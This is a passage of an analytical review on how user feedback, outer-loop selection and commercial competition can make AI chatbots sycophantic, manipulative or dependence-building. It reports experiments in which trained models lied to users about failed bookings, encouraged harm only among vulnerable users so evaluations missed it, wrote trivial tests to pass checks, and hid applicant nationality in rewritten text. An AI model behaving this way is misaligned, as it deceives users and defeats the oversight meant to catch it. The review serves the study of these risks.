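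OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25, and users complained almost at once. One of them asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let behavior problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to take its hands-on testers more seriously.

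The fix was incomplete. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the late March update. They note that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates, including GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to restore an even earlier version because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

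In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI began to let people choose a friendlier personality. When the company prepared to retire GPT-4o in early 2026, a small group of users begged Altman to keep it, as Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI said it had taken the demand for GPT-4o's warmth into account in later models. The pressure toward sycophancy remained, even though everyone involved knew about the problem by then. A company can try to make a chatbot warm without making it sycophantic, but ratings and return visits don't measure the difference.

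### Training on simulated users

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the incident can't show what user ratings do by themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024) reports an experiment that comes closer to isolating their effect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe, talk to simulated users played by other language models. They trained it toward the conversations these users liked and away from those they disliked, then repeated the process with the new version.

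In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. Users can't see the tool fail, and they tend to give a bad rating when the chatbot tells them about the error. Over rounds of training, the chatbot stopped mentioning errors and instead told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users who resembled therapy patients wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or become violent, and the chatbot learned to give it. The original model did almost none of this in either setting. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

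In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. That is plausible for a hidden booking error, which anyone could miss, but not for therapy, where many people would value an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the simulated patients reward good advice and a minority reward encouragement of harmful behavior. When they reduced the minority to 2%, the trained model gave that group this encouragement and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice.

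A chatbot that flattered everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so only one that told the groups apart could get the best score. It could tell them apart by the simulated patients' background descriptions, which suggested that the vulnerable patients were gullible or depended on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the effect did not need such an obvious hint. Any difference between users would be enough if it predicted which behavior they would reward. In the three-style example, each style treats all its users alike, so flattery spreads only if it does better on average. That limit does not apply to a model that can adapt to each user.

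It also makes the harm hard to find. Someone who read fifty randomly chosen conversations from this model would come across one vulnerable user on average. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

The remedies were disappointing too. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the test scores. Williams and colleagues had better results in some settings when another model removed harmful conversations before they could be used as good examples in training. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but training then selected for harmful behavior that the filter was worse at recognizing, and the chatbot more often steered users away from booking.

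It is harder to say whether the chatbot intended any of this. Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, unseen by the user, before it answered. The model almost always defended the harmful advice as good for the user. Quite often it proposed to manipulate or deceive users for the users' own benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful aim without claiming to help them. This reads like a plan, but earlier research had shown that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer, and the training here had not used written reasoning at all. Williams and colleagues suspect that the model was justifying what training had already rewarded, and they draw no firm conclusion about intent.

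The researchers specified only the conversations and the ratings, and the model became manipulative without anyone having to give it intentions. The experiment does not prove, however, that the model lacked intentions.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that only a small fraction of real people need to resemble the vulnerable simulated users. That is reasonable, since the result held when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, but it doesn't show how strongly real users' ratings favor bad answers.

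In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues tested whether people prefer answers that agree with them. They took three large collections of answers that people had compared in pairs, and used a grading model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. In all three, the two answers most often tied on agreement. When they differed, people more often chose the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right.

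The exceptions depended on who was judging and how the researchers had asked. When the user made an invalid moral claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators in Community Alignment, a collection that samples people from five countries to study their values, slightly favored the less agreeable one. Human feedback in general does not seem to teach flattery, but feedback from particular people on particular subjects might. Williams and colleagues' result makes the small averages less reassuring, because a model that can recognize those people and subjects could flatter only in those cases.

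Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that sycophancy can increase without further training. When they placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models. By comparison, they trained a small model to satisfy an automated judge that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, and inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the same values were played down in training. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect. The profile result makes it harder to attribute GPT-4o's sycophancy to training alone, since OpenAI changed the model's memory in the same update. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

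### When audiences choose the message

A thumbs-up comes from the person whom the chatbot is supposed to help. Companies also use language models to write for people they want to win over, such as customers and voters. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when the audience's choice becomes the training signal. (Moloch is a common nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

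Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The models had instructions to stick to the truth. Each model wrote two versions of every message, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. One training method taught the model to write more like the winning messages. A second method also taught it to predict what the audience would say about each message. Another model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with their sources and flagged false claims.

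The results below are for the second method. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained self, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
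| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's summary gives more dramatic numbers, but some of them pair results from different models or training methods. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama trained with the first method, while the 14% rise in deceptive marketing listed beside it comes from Llama trained with the second. The election figures mix the two models. The best-known pairing, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, does come from a single model, Qwen. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from about two in a hundred to about five.

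The pattern still holds in most rows, and it also held for populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behavior. The exception is the last row, where Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The Price equation allows for this, and also for the result with Qwen's sales pitches, where false claims increased although the pitches hardly sold any better.

The false claims also probably weren't the main reason the pitches sold better. After training, about three more of Llama's sales pitches per thousand were misleading, which is far too few to explain a gain of almost six percentage points. Something else must have produced most of the gain, perhaps livelier or more specific wording, and the false claims probably came along with it. Specific details make better copy whether or not they are true. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the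 product description named no such material.

El and Zou checked one result with people, who chose the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the simulated audience's preferences carried over to real people in that task, though the comparison did not separately test the pitches that contained false claims.

### Real conversations and their ratings

None of these experiments shows how often chatbots harm their users in ordinary use. Sharma and three colleagues looked for signs of such harm in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and one of the other two is Raymond Douglas, who drew the distinction between selective and predictive optimization. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models screen and classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.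 On a test set, more than 95% of the classifications fell within one step of a human rating on a four-step scale from none to severe.

Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for such harm, for example when a chatbot confirms a user's belief in a government plot. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, usually of something the user had asked the chatbot to confirm. Clear signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048%. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships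 and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

These rates are low, but chatbots have a very large number of conversations. If Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Claude's rate may well not apply to other chatbots, because models and their users differ.

User ratings matter more for selection than these rates do. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for beliefs, value judgments and actions. Ratings were also above average when users had come to believe something false. They were well below average when users had acted against their values, often by sending a message the chatbot had drafted, because many of these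 users had already come back to express regret. Users can give a low rating for harm they notice in time, but those who don't realize they were deceived rate the conversation as if it had served them well.

This doesn't establish that users prefer the harmful answer to a better one. Only some people leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. A high rating also doesn't automatically become a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies. Choosing the answers the model scored highest didn't change the rate of such replies much. Apparently Anthropic's training had removed most of the raw ratings' bias toward these replies but hadn't biased the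 model against them.

### A sycophantic adviser that helped on average

The best evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an experiment by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to forecast a company's earnings. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

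The chatbot was sycophantic. It agreed with participants and flattered them in all 30 tasks, and it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet it moved participants who leaned opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the gap between people who decided alone. Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the two groups to move further apart, as they would if sycophancy pushed people further in the direction they already favored. In tasks with a correct answer, participants also came closer to it.

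Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions things people have overlooked. But when they made the chatbot more sycophantic, by instructing it to help participants feel confident in the choice they were leaning toward, the groups no longer moved measurably closer together. Participants also became more certain of their decisions than with the ordinary chatbot, and their accuracy improved less, though the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant.

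The researchers then asked whether the market would make chatbots worse. On the supply side, they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no clear upward trend from 2024 on. On the demand side, participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. They also didn't tend to seek advice on the decisions where it polarized them most.

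The flat trend is a real difficulty for anyone who expects user demand to push flattery ever higher, but it is weaker evidence that demand has no effect. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level of validation that users like best. If so, selection would have no reason to push that level higher, and the trend would be flat. All 54 models leaned the same way, which is consistent with this explanation. OpenAI's experience fits it in part, since HH went beyond what many users would tolerate. But HH had first won its A/B test, so the level that wins a test isn't always the level that people accept in regular use.

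The experiment measured an average over investment choices and giving games, which differs from what Sharma and colleagues counted. That average can improve while a small number of people come to serious harm over relationships or delusions. At Claude's overall rate, about eight of the experiment's roughly 10,000 conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs, and probably fewer given their topics. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more damage where people's identity or self-image is at stake. Together, the two findings suggest that chatbots can improve most people's decisions and still seriously harm a few.

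### Harm to users and control over the product

There is now evidence for Boudry's remark about obsequiousness, which bears on the first of the three questions, whether selection without planning can produce harmful behavior. The strongest evidence is Williams and colleagues' experiment, because the harmful behavior was almost absent until the ratings brought it out. OpenAI's update shows that such behavior can also pass a real company's checks, even when its staff know of the danger. (How responsible the people who choose the measure are for the result is a separate question.) Neither case settles how much harm the process does overall, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results count against assuming that it does the typical user much harm.

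Still, HH was in general use for only a few days. OpenAI's staff saw the problem, decided what to do and did it, and the model did nothing to stop them. In Chin and colleagues' terms, some users lost control at their own level, while the company above them could still sense, decide and intervene. Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish the harm they measured from the gradual disempowerment that others fear. They write that gradual disempowerment is more permanent and structural, because people would lose their roles in the economy and culture and with them the means of acting on their values. They think this could happen with or without the kind of harm they measured.

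OpenAI may not always notice when a model has gone wrong, though. It learned about HH from users who recognized the flattery and mocked it in public. A model that flattered only a receptive 2% of users, like the one Williams and colleagues trained, might have drawn no such complaints. OpenAI also uses ratings to detect problems, but in the Claude data, people who had come to believe something false gave better ratings than average. A company that relied on ratings alone would conclude that it had served these users well. OpenAI now has other checks, including tests for sycophancy and searches of conversations for signs of distress. It can still correct the product if it uses these checks and is willing to act on the results when usage figures favor leaving the product unchanged.

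## How long-term effects can shape a system that looks only one step ahead

Users can give flattery a thumbs-up within seconds, so a rating collected after a single reply is enough to select for it. The changes that matter most for gradual loss of control are slower. People may come to rely on a system, stop checking it, or acquire tastes that it can easily satisfy, and these changes may raise its scores only weeks or months later. A myopic learner, trained only on the immediate result of each action, gets no credit for these later gains, so it seems that only a system that looks ahead could exploit slow changes in its users.

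Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this idea on small artificial learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their motivating example is a news service scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. Better predictions raise the score, but so does a change in the audience that makes clicks easier to predict, for instance if readers with unusual tastes give up and leave. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm's own behavior changes the data it later receives. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm helps drivers avoid the crashes it predicts, but it lets the news service score well without doing its job.

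### Incentives that are present but hidden

Krueger and colleagues describe incentives in terms that don't imply the learner wants anything. An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would raise the score. It is hidden from a learner if the learner would not pick up the behavior more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training, and revealed otherwise. A learner pursues an incentive if it behaves in the rewarded way. It may fail to pursue even a revealed incentive because the behavior is too hard to learn.

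Suppose the news service learns only from whether each click matched its prediction. Losing the unpredictable readers would raise next month's accuracy, so there is an incentive to drive them away. That incentive is hidden because nothing in today's training connects today's choice of article with next month's accuracy. Krueger and colleagues asked whether it would stay hidden if developers changed the training method but kept scoring the system the same way.

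The change under study was population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it scores them all and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings, such as how fast each learner adjusts, before training resumes. This is an outer loop, a slower selection process that acts on the results of a faster one.

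### The prediction test and the prisoner's dilemma

In the prediction test, a learner makes two numerical predictions each round and receives a penalty equal to its squared errors. Both targets are random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. The first target has a variance of σ² in one state and is exactly zero in the other. The second target has a variance of 1 in both states. If the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, the next round takes place in the state where the first target is zero.

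Predicting 0.5 instead of 0 adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the expected penalty now, but the quiet state removes σ² from the penalty in the next round. If σ² is larger than 0.25, a learner that keeps making a bad second prediction does better over many rounds, even though it does worse on each prediction considered alone. Krueger and colleagues count this as failing the test, because they want a learner that predicts well and leaves the world as it is.

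The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +1/2 | 0 |

Whatever happened last round, defecting gives 1/2 more reward in the current round. But cooperating adds 1 to the next round's reward, so a learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round and one that always defects gets −1/2. The discount factor, the weight a learner gives to the next round's reward relative to this one's, is set to zero. A truly myopic learner should therefore defect, which is the desired result here. Cooperation is a sign that effects on the future have influenced the learner.

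Without the outer loop, ordinary myopic learners passed both tests, almost never acting on the hidden incentives. With population-based training, large populations often failed. In the dilemma, the failing populations cooperated more than they defected, although the reward and the learners' own discount factor of zero were unchanged. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found more failures in larger populations, which contain more unusual learners for the outer loop to copy, and with shorter intervals, which give it more chances to copy them.

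### Why copying the best performers changed the behavior

The outer loop scored each learner only on the last round of the interval, but the reward in that round depends partly on the learner's previous move. A habitual cooperator scores 0 and a habitual defector scores −1/2, so copying the best scorers tends to spread cooperation. In Price equation terms, cooperation and score can covary positively across the population even while each learner's own training pushes it toward defection.

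Krueger and colleagues work through the start of an example with five cooperators, in which the outer loop acts after every round. One learner switches to defection and earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so a copy of it replaces one of them. In the next round, the new defector earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. If we continue the example by the same rule, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0, so copies of cooperators replace the defectors one by one. This happens without any learner having to foresee that defection's advantage lasts only one round.

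An outer loop could favor cooperation through two mechanisms. It can evaluate learners over more than one round. It can also pick up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated recently and is now benefiting from it. To separate the two, an experiment replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over the last several rounds. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the total covered more than one round, as expected from the first mechanism.

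The test of the second mechanism had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings. The learner had a discount factor of zero and chose the action with the higher estimate, except for the tenth of the time when it acted at random. If cooperation and defection had been equally common in the previous round, defection would have had the higher estimate, 0 against −1/2. But the learner tends to repeat its previous action. Repeated defection keeps earning −1/2, while repeated cooperation keeps earning 0, so the two estimates can end up equal. In 10 of 30 runs the learner cooperated most of the time, and cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps.

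In these failures, the researchers had given the learner one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without a start like this, it always learned to defect. Q-learning's failures are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary training than the outer-loop results, but they show that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior.

The proposed remedy was context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the score of the competitor that takes its place, not its own. In both tests, this brought the unwanted behavior down to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on cooperation. The exception was populations of ten with an outer loop acting after every step, which still cooperated up to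 20% of the time.

### The simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy version of the news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a level of loyalty, which determines how often they visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. When a user visits, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something according to those interests. The user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article. Its interest in that article's topic also rises, regardless of what the user clicked.

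Some change in the audience is therefore built into the simulation, so the experiment can test only whether an outer loop makes that change larger. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 learners, with and without population-based training. This outer loop acted every ten steps and selected learners for accuracy. It made accuracy rise faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of user.

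More accurate recommenders might change their audiences more for reasons unrelated to the outer loop, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those with the outer loop changed the audience less than those without it when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that level. Context swapping did not help this time. It mostly made learning harder for recommenders without the outer loop, and it did not significantly affect how much those with the outer loop changed the audience. The researchers think this is because the audiences in different copies of the environment become less alike, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another.

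These experiments are good evidence that lookahead isn't necessary, since one working counterexample is enough to show that, but they are much weaker evidence about real products. Krueger and colleagues made the two tests extremely simple so that a learner would pursue any incentive it could pick up, and the news results hold only under certain conditions, such as the mix of users changing faster than their interests. Population-based training also copies a learner's internal parameters many times in one run, which gives it more influence than most outer loops have. A company that releases a few models a year selects far less often. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses the same results and warns that, depending on the details, an outer loop may exert much weaker selection pressure than gradient descent.

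An outer loop also has its own horizon. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) criticizes standard population-based training as greedy because it compares learners by their performance over one interval, and so eliminates settings that would have done better in the long run. The paper proposes running several groups of learners, with selection at a different frequency in each. An outer loop can expose a myopic learner to slow effects, but only those that show up in the scores the loop compares.

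A myopic recommender can also slowly change its users without any outer loop, even though it may not exploit those changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations in which a recommender that served only users' current tastes still pushed those tastes toward the same spot, though less strongly than one trained for long-term engagement. On the paper's measure of unwanted change, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than one trained to avoid such changes.

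### Shortening the horizon on purpose

If long horizons are a danger, one response is to shorten them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method for doing this, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA gives it credit only for the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The foresight comes from the overseer, and the system learns only those long-term strategies whose steps look good to the overseer beforehand.

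Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings where a cheat takes more than one step. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that almost any program could pass. With MONA, it got a lower measured score, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide the case from the rewritten text. The data were rigged so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this.

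The third setting was a small grid in which a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects this, so a program that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. With a horizon of one step and good guidance from the overseer, the program did the job properly, but as the horizon grew, it began to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast using released data from a neural network version, which cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training and never under MONA. When Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one learned from examples, cheating did not return, but the program did the intended job only 11.9% of the time. Those training runs were very short, so the low rate is probably due more to insufficient training than to the learned overseer.

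The cheating came back when approval depended on results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used the outcome as the overseer's estimate. The model in training was still optimizing only one step, but it soon learned to hide the nationality again because the outcome was now part of its immediate score. Population-based training had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' tests. In both cases, the learner remained myopic, but the score that shaped it reflected later effects. A company that trained models with MONA and then kept whichever earned the most over six months might undo some of the protection in the same way, though these experiments didn't test that.

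Farquhar and colleagues describe other limits of MONA. It can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as sycophancy. A system trained with it may also perform worse, because it won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems.

A short horizon can even make things worse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains that a shorter horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less worthwhile, but also hides long-term costs. For example, clickbait gets the next click but erodes users' trust, so a recommender judged on the next click would choose it, while one judged over a longer period would not. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that longer horizons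 also make slower forms of manipulation possible, and these are probably harder to detect. It adds that repeated retraining and tuning might push even short-term recommenders toward whatever long-term manipulation is most profitable. That suggestion is based on experiments by Krueger and colleagues, not on measurements of a real platform.

### Scoring one reply by whether the user comes back

According to *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve users' well-being, developers rarely measure long-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into training signals. If so, the slow effects of most chatbots have little influence on their training. But at least one company, Slingshot AI, has trained a chatbot on such effects. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes this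 work on Ash, the company's mental health chatbot.

Researchers trained a separate model to predict what the user would do after each reply, such as whether they would agree, complain, write a longer message or return within some number of days. They used these predictions to pick the best of several possible replies, then trained the chatbot to prefer replies of that kind. Choosing replies by their predicted consequences is a form of planning, but it happens during training, and the finished chatbot can simply produce the kind of reply that scored well.

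In simulated conversations, choosing replies only by how likely the user was predicted to return produced less than half the gain in predicted retention that a mixture of 26 behaviors did. One reply makes little difference to whether someone comes back days later, which supports the claim that long-term results are a weak training signal. However, rewarding only the user's agreement produced 95% of the mixture's gain. A company that wants a long-term result may therefore find an immediate signal that leads to it, as happened here with a signal that favored sycophancy.

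Zhu and colleagues ran the simulations to catch such problems before release. The mixture they used also rewarded signs of progress in therapy, and they report that the resulting chatbot improved both retention and those signs in a live A/B test. In the simulations, users tended to agree less with the trained versions, even though the mixture rewarded agreement. Ash is therefore an example of training on long-term results, but not of harm from that training.

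### Oberman's adviser

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026) analyzes when an adviser benefits from building up a user's reliance. It considers an adviser that can only talk. Someone starts asking it for driving directions, finds that it is usually right, and stops checking. A year later, they follow the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. Their goals are the same as before, but they have lost the habit of overruling the advice.

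In each round the adviser either answers as helpfully as it can or sends a message that cultivates reliance, one that is engaging or flattering but slightly less useful. The model uses six symbols:

- ε is reliance, the share of the person's behavior that currently follows the advice, from 0 to 1.
- η is how strongly a cultivating message builds reliance. A plain answer builds none.
- δ is the share of reliance that fades each round.
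- c is the approval the adviser gives up when it cultivates instead of answering.
- α is the extra approval that comes with reliance, on the assumption that people who already defer to an adviser question it less and rate the same answer higher.
- γ is the adviser's discount factor. A higher γ means a longer horizon.

After a cultivating message, reliance changes as follows:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

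The factor 1 − ε is there because someone who already follows most of the advice has little independence left to lose. Each round, the adviser's reward is the approval its message receives plus αε.

Suppose the person starts with no reliance. One cultivating message costs c now and raises reliance by η. That adds αη to the next round's approval, then αη(1 − δ) to the one after, and so on as the effect fades. With discounting, these gains add up to γαη ÷ (1 − γ(1 − δ)). Setting this sum equal to c and solving for γ gives the patience threshold:

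γ* = c ÷ (αη + c(1 − δ))

At or below the threshold, the best policy is to answer in every round. Above it, some cultivation pays.

Oberman's worked example has α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so the adviser loses a tenth of a point by sending a cultivating message but permanently raises reliance by one percentage point. The threshold discount factor is 0.1 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.909, so an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 is patient enough to benefit from cultivation if the relationship lasts.

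If reliance returns to zero at the end of each session, the session must be long enough for the later gains to exceed the initial loss. Sending a message in the first round of a 15-round session loses the adviser 0.1 and gains it 0.01 in each of the 14 rounds that follow. After discounting, those gains total about 0.097, which is less than the loss. In a 16-round session they total about 0.102, which is more. Oberman concludes that the best adviser never cultivates reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions.

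The best policy changes sharply, but its effect barely changes. In a 16-round session, the best adviser cultivates reliance only in the opening message, which raises it to just 1%. The model becomes worrying when relationships are long. With no resets and a discount factor of 0.95, the best adviser cultivates for 64 rounds and stops when reliance reaches about 47%. At a discount factor of 0.99, it stops at about 90%. If 5% of reliance fades each round, however, the threshold discount factor rises to about 0.952, so at 0.95 the best adviser no longer cultivates at all.

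In the same example, the person values a hard task at 1 and an easy one at 0, and without advice would always choose the hard one. The adviser pushes the easy one. The person can then still guarantee themselves 1 − ε per round. A check at launch that limits how far each message can move the person, given their current reliance, never catches this, because every message passes while reliance keeps growing. An outside cap on reliance limits how much of this guarantee the person can lose, and short sessions remove the adviser's reason to cultivate reliance. Oberman notes that neither measure can undo the effects of choices the person has already made.

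### Two ways to arrive at the same policy

Oberman's theorem describes the best policy for a given reward and horizon, but not how a real adviser would come to follow it. An adviser that understood the reliance equation could work out the policy in advance, which would be planning. Selection could also favor cultivation if a company tried several advisers and kept the one that earned the most approval over the long term.

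Oberman's numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a company tests two advisers. One always answers, the other always cultivates, and neither predicts anything. A plain answer earns 1 point of approval, and nobody relies on either adviser at the start. The company adds up the approval without discounting it.

| Rounds in the trial | Total for answering | Total for cultivating | Reliance on the cultivator at the end |
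|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 20 | 20 | 19.8 | 18% |
| 50 | 50 | 55.5 | 39% |
| 100 | 100 | 126.6 | 63% |

The cultivating adviser pulls ahead at 23 rounds. The company therefore keeps the answering adviser if it stops the trial after 20 rounds, but the cultivating one if it waits until 50. An adviser trained only on the approval for each reply would learn to answer, since cultivating always earns 0.1 less approval at the time. Training on each reply and selection over a long trial would then favor opposite habits, as in Krueger and colleagues' dilemma.

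*Alignment by Socialization (2026)* makes a similar point more generally. It treats an AI agent's deployed copies or successive versions as a lineage and adopts an evolutionary model in which selection favors the behavior that maximizes the lineage's long-run growth. If an agent's copies multiplied because people had come to depend on them, this selection would favor dependence whether or not any copy could predict it. But this again describes only what selection favors in a model. Selection can produce an adviser that cultivates dependence only if one is among the variants and the trial is long enough. An adviser that plans could in principle find that policy without such a trial.

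Oberman's model also leaves out a good deal, as the paper acknowledges. It represents reliance as a single number, although people may trust an adviser about directions but not about money. The quality of the advice doesn't affect reliance, so nobody in the model learns to trust a good adviser or stop trusting a bad one. People can follow a message or ignore it, but they can't use it to improve their own plans. The model also omits changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practice, both of which could make matters worse. The approval bonus α is an assumption, and without it there would be no reason to cultivate reliance. Sharma and colleagues found that some misled users gave Claude better ratings than average, which is compatible with such a bonus, but they measured harmful conversations, not growing reliance.

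A system can exploit slow changes in its users without looking ahead, provided that something else selects on the results of those changes. The evidence comes from toy experiments and formal models, and nobody has yet shown this happening over months in a real chatbot. How likely it is depends heavily on what companies measure. This week's ratings would mostly miss the benefits of reliance. But if a company judges its models by whether customers renew a yearly subscription, its measure would capture those benefits, even if no one there had set out to make people dependent.

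## Competition among companies and among AI systems

A company can change the measure it uses to judge its chatbots, but it still has to earn more than it spends. A habit can therefore spread through an industry simply because firms with that habit grow and others close. If the firms that hand the most decisions to AI earn the most, they could come to dominate the economy even if nobody who runs them wants people to lose influence.

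### Profitable firms without profit maximizers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists don't need the usual textbook assumption that firms maximize profit. Firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers had in mind. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian also argued that under uncertainty, "maximize profit" doesn't even make sense as advice. If one plan has a higher average return than another but a greater risk of heavy losses, a manager can't use that rule to choose between them.

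Alchian imagined thousands of travelers who each pick a road out of Chicago at random. Only one road has gas stations, so soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might think their drivers had planned well. If the gas stations moved to another road, the traffic would appear there instead, even though no driver had changed course.

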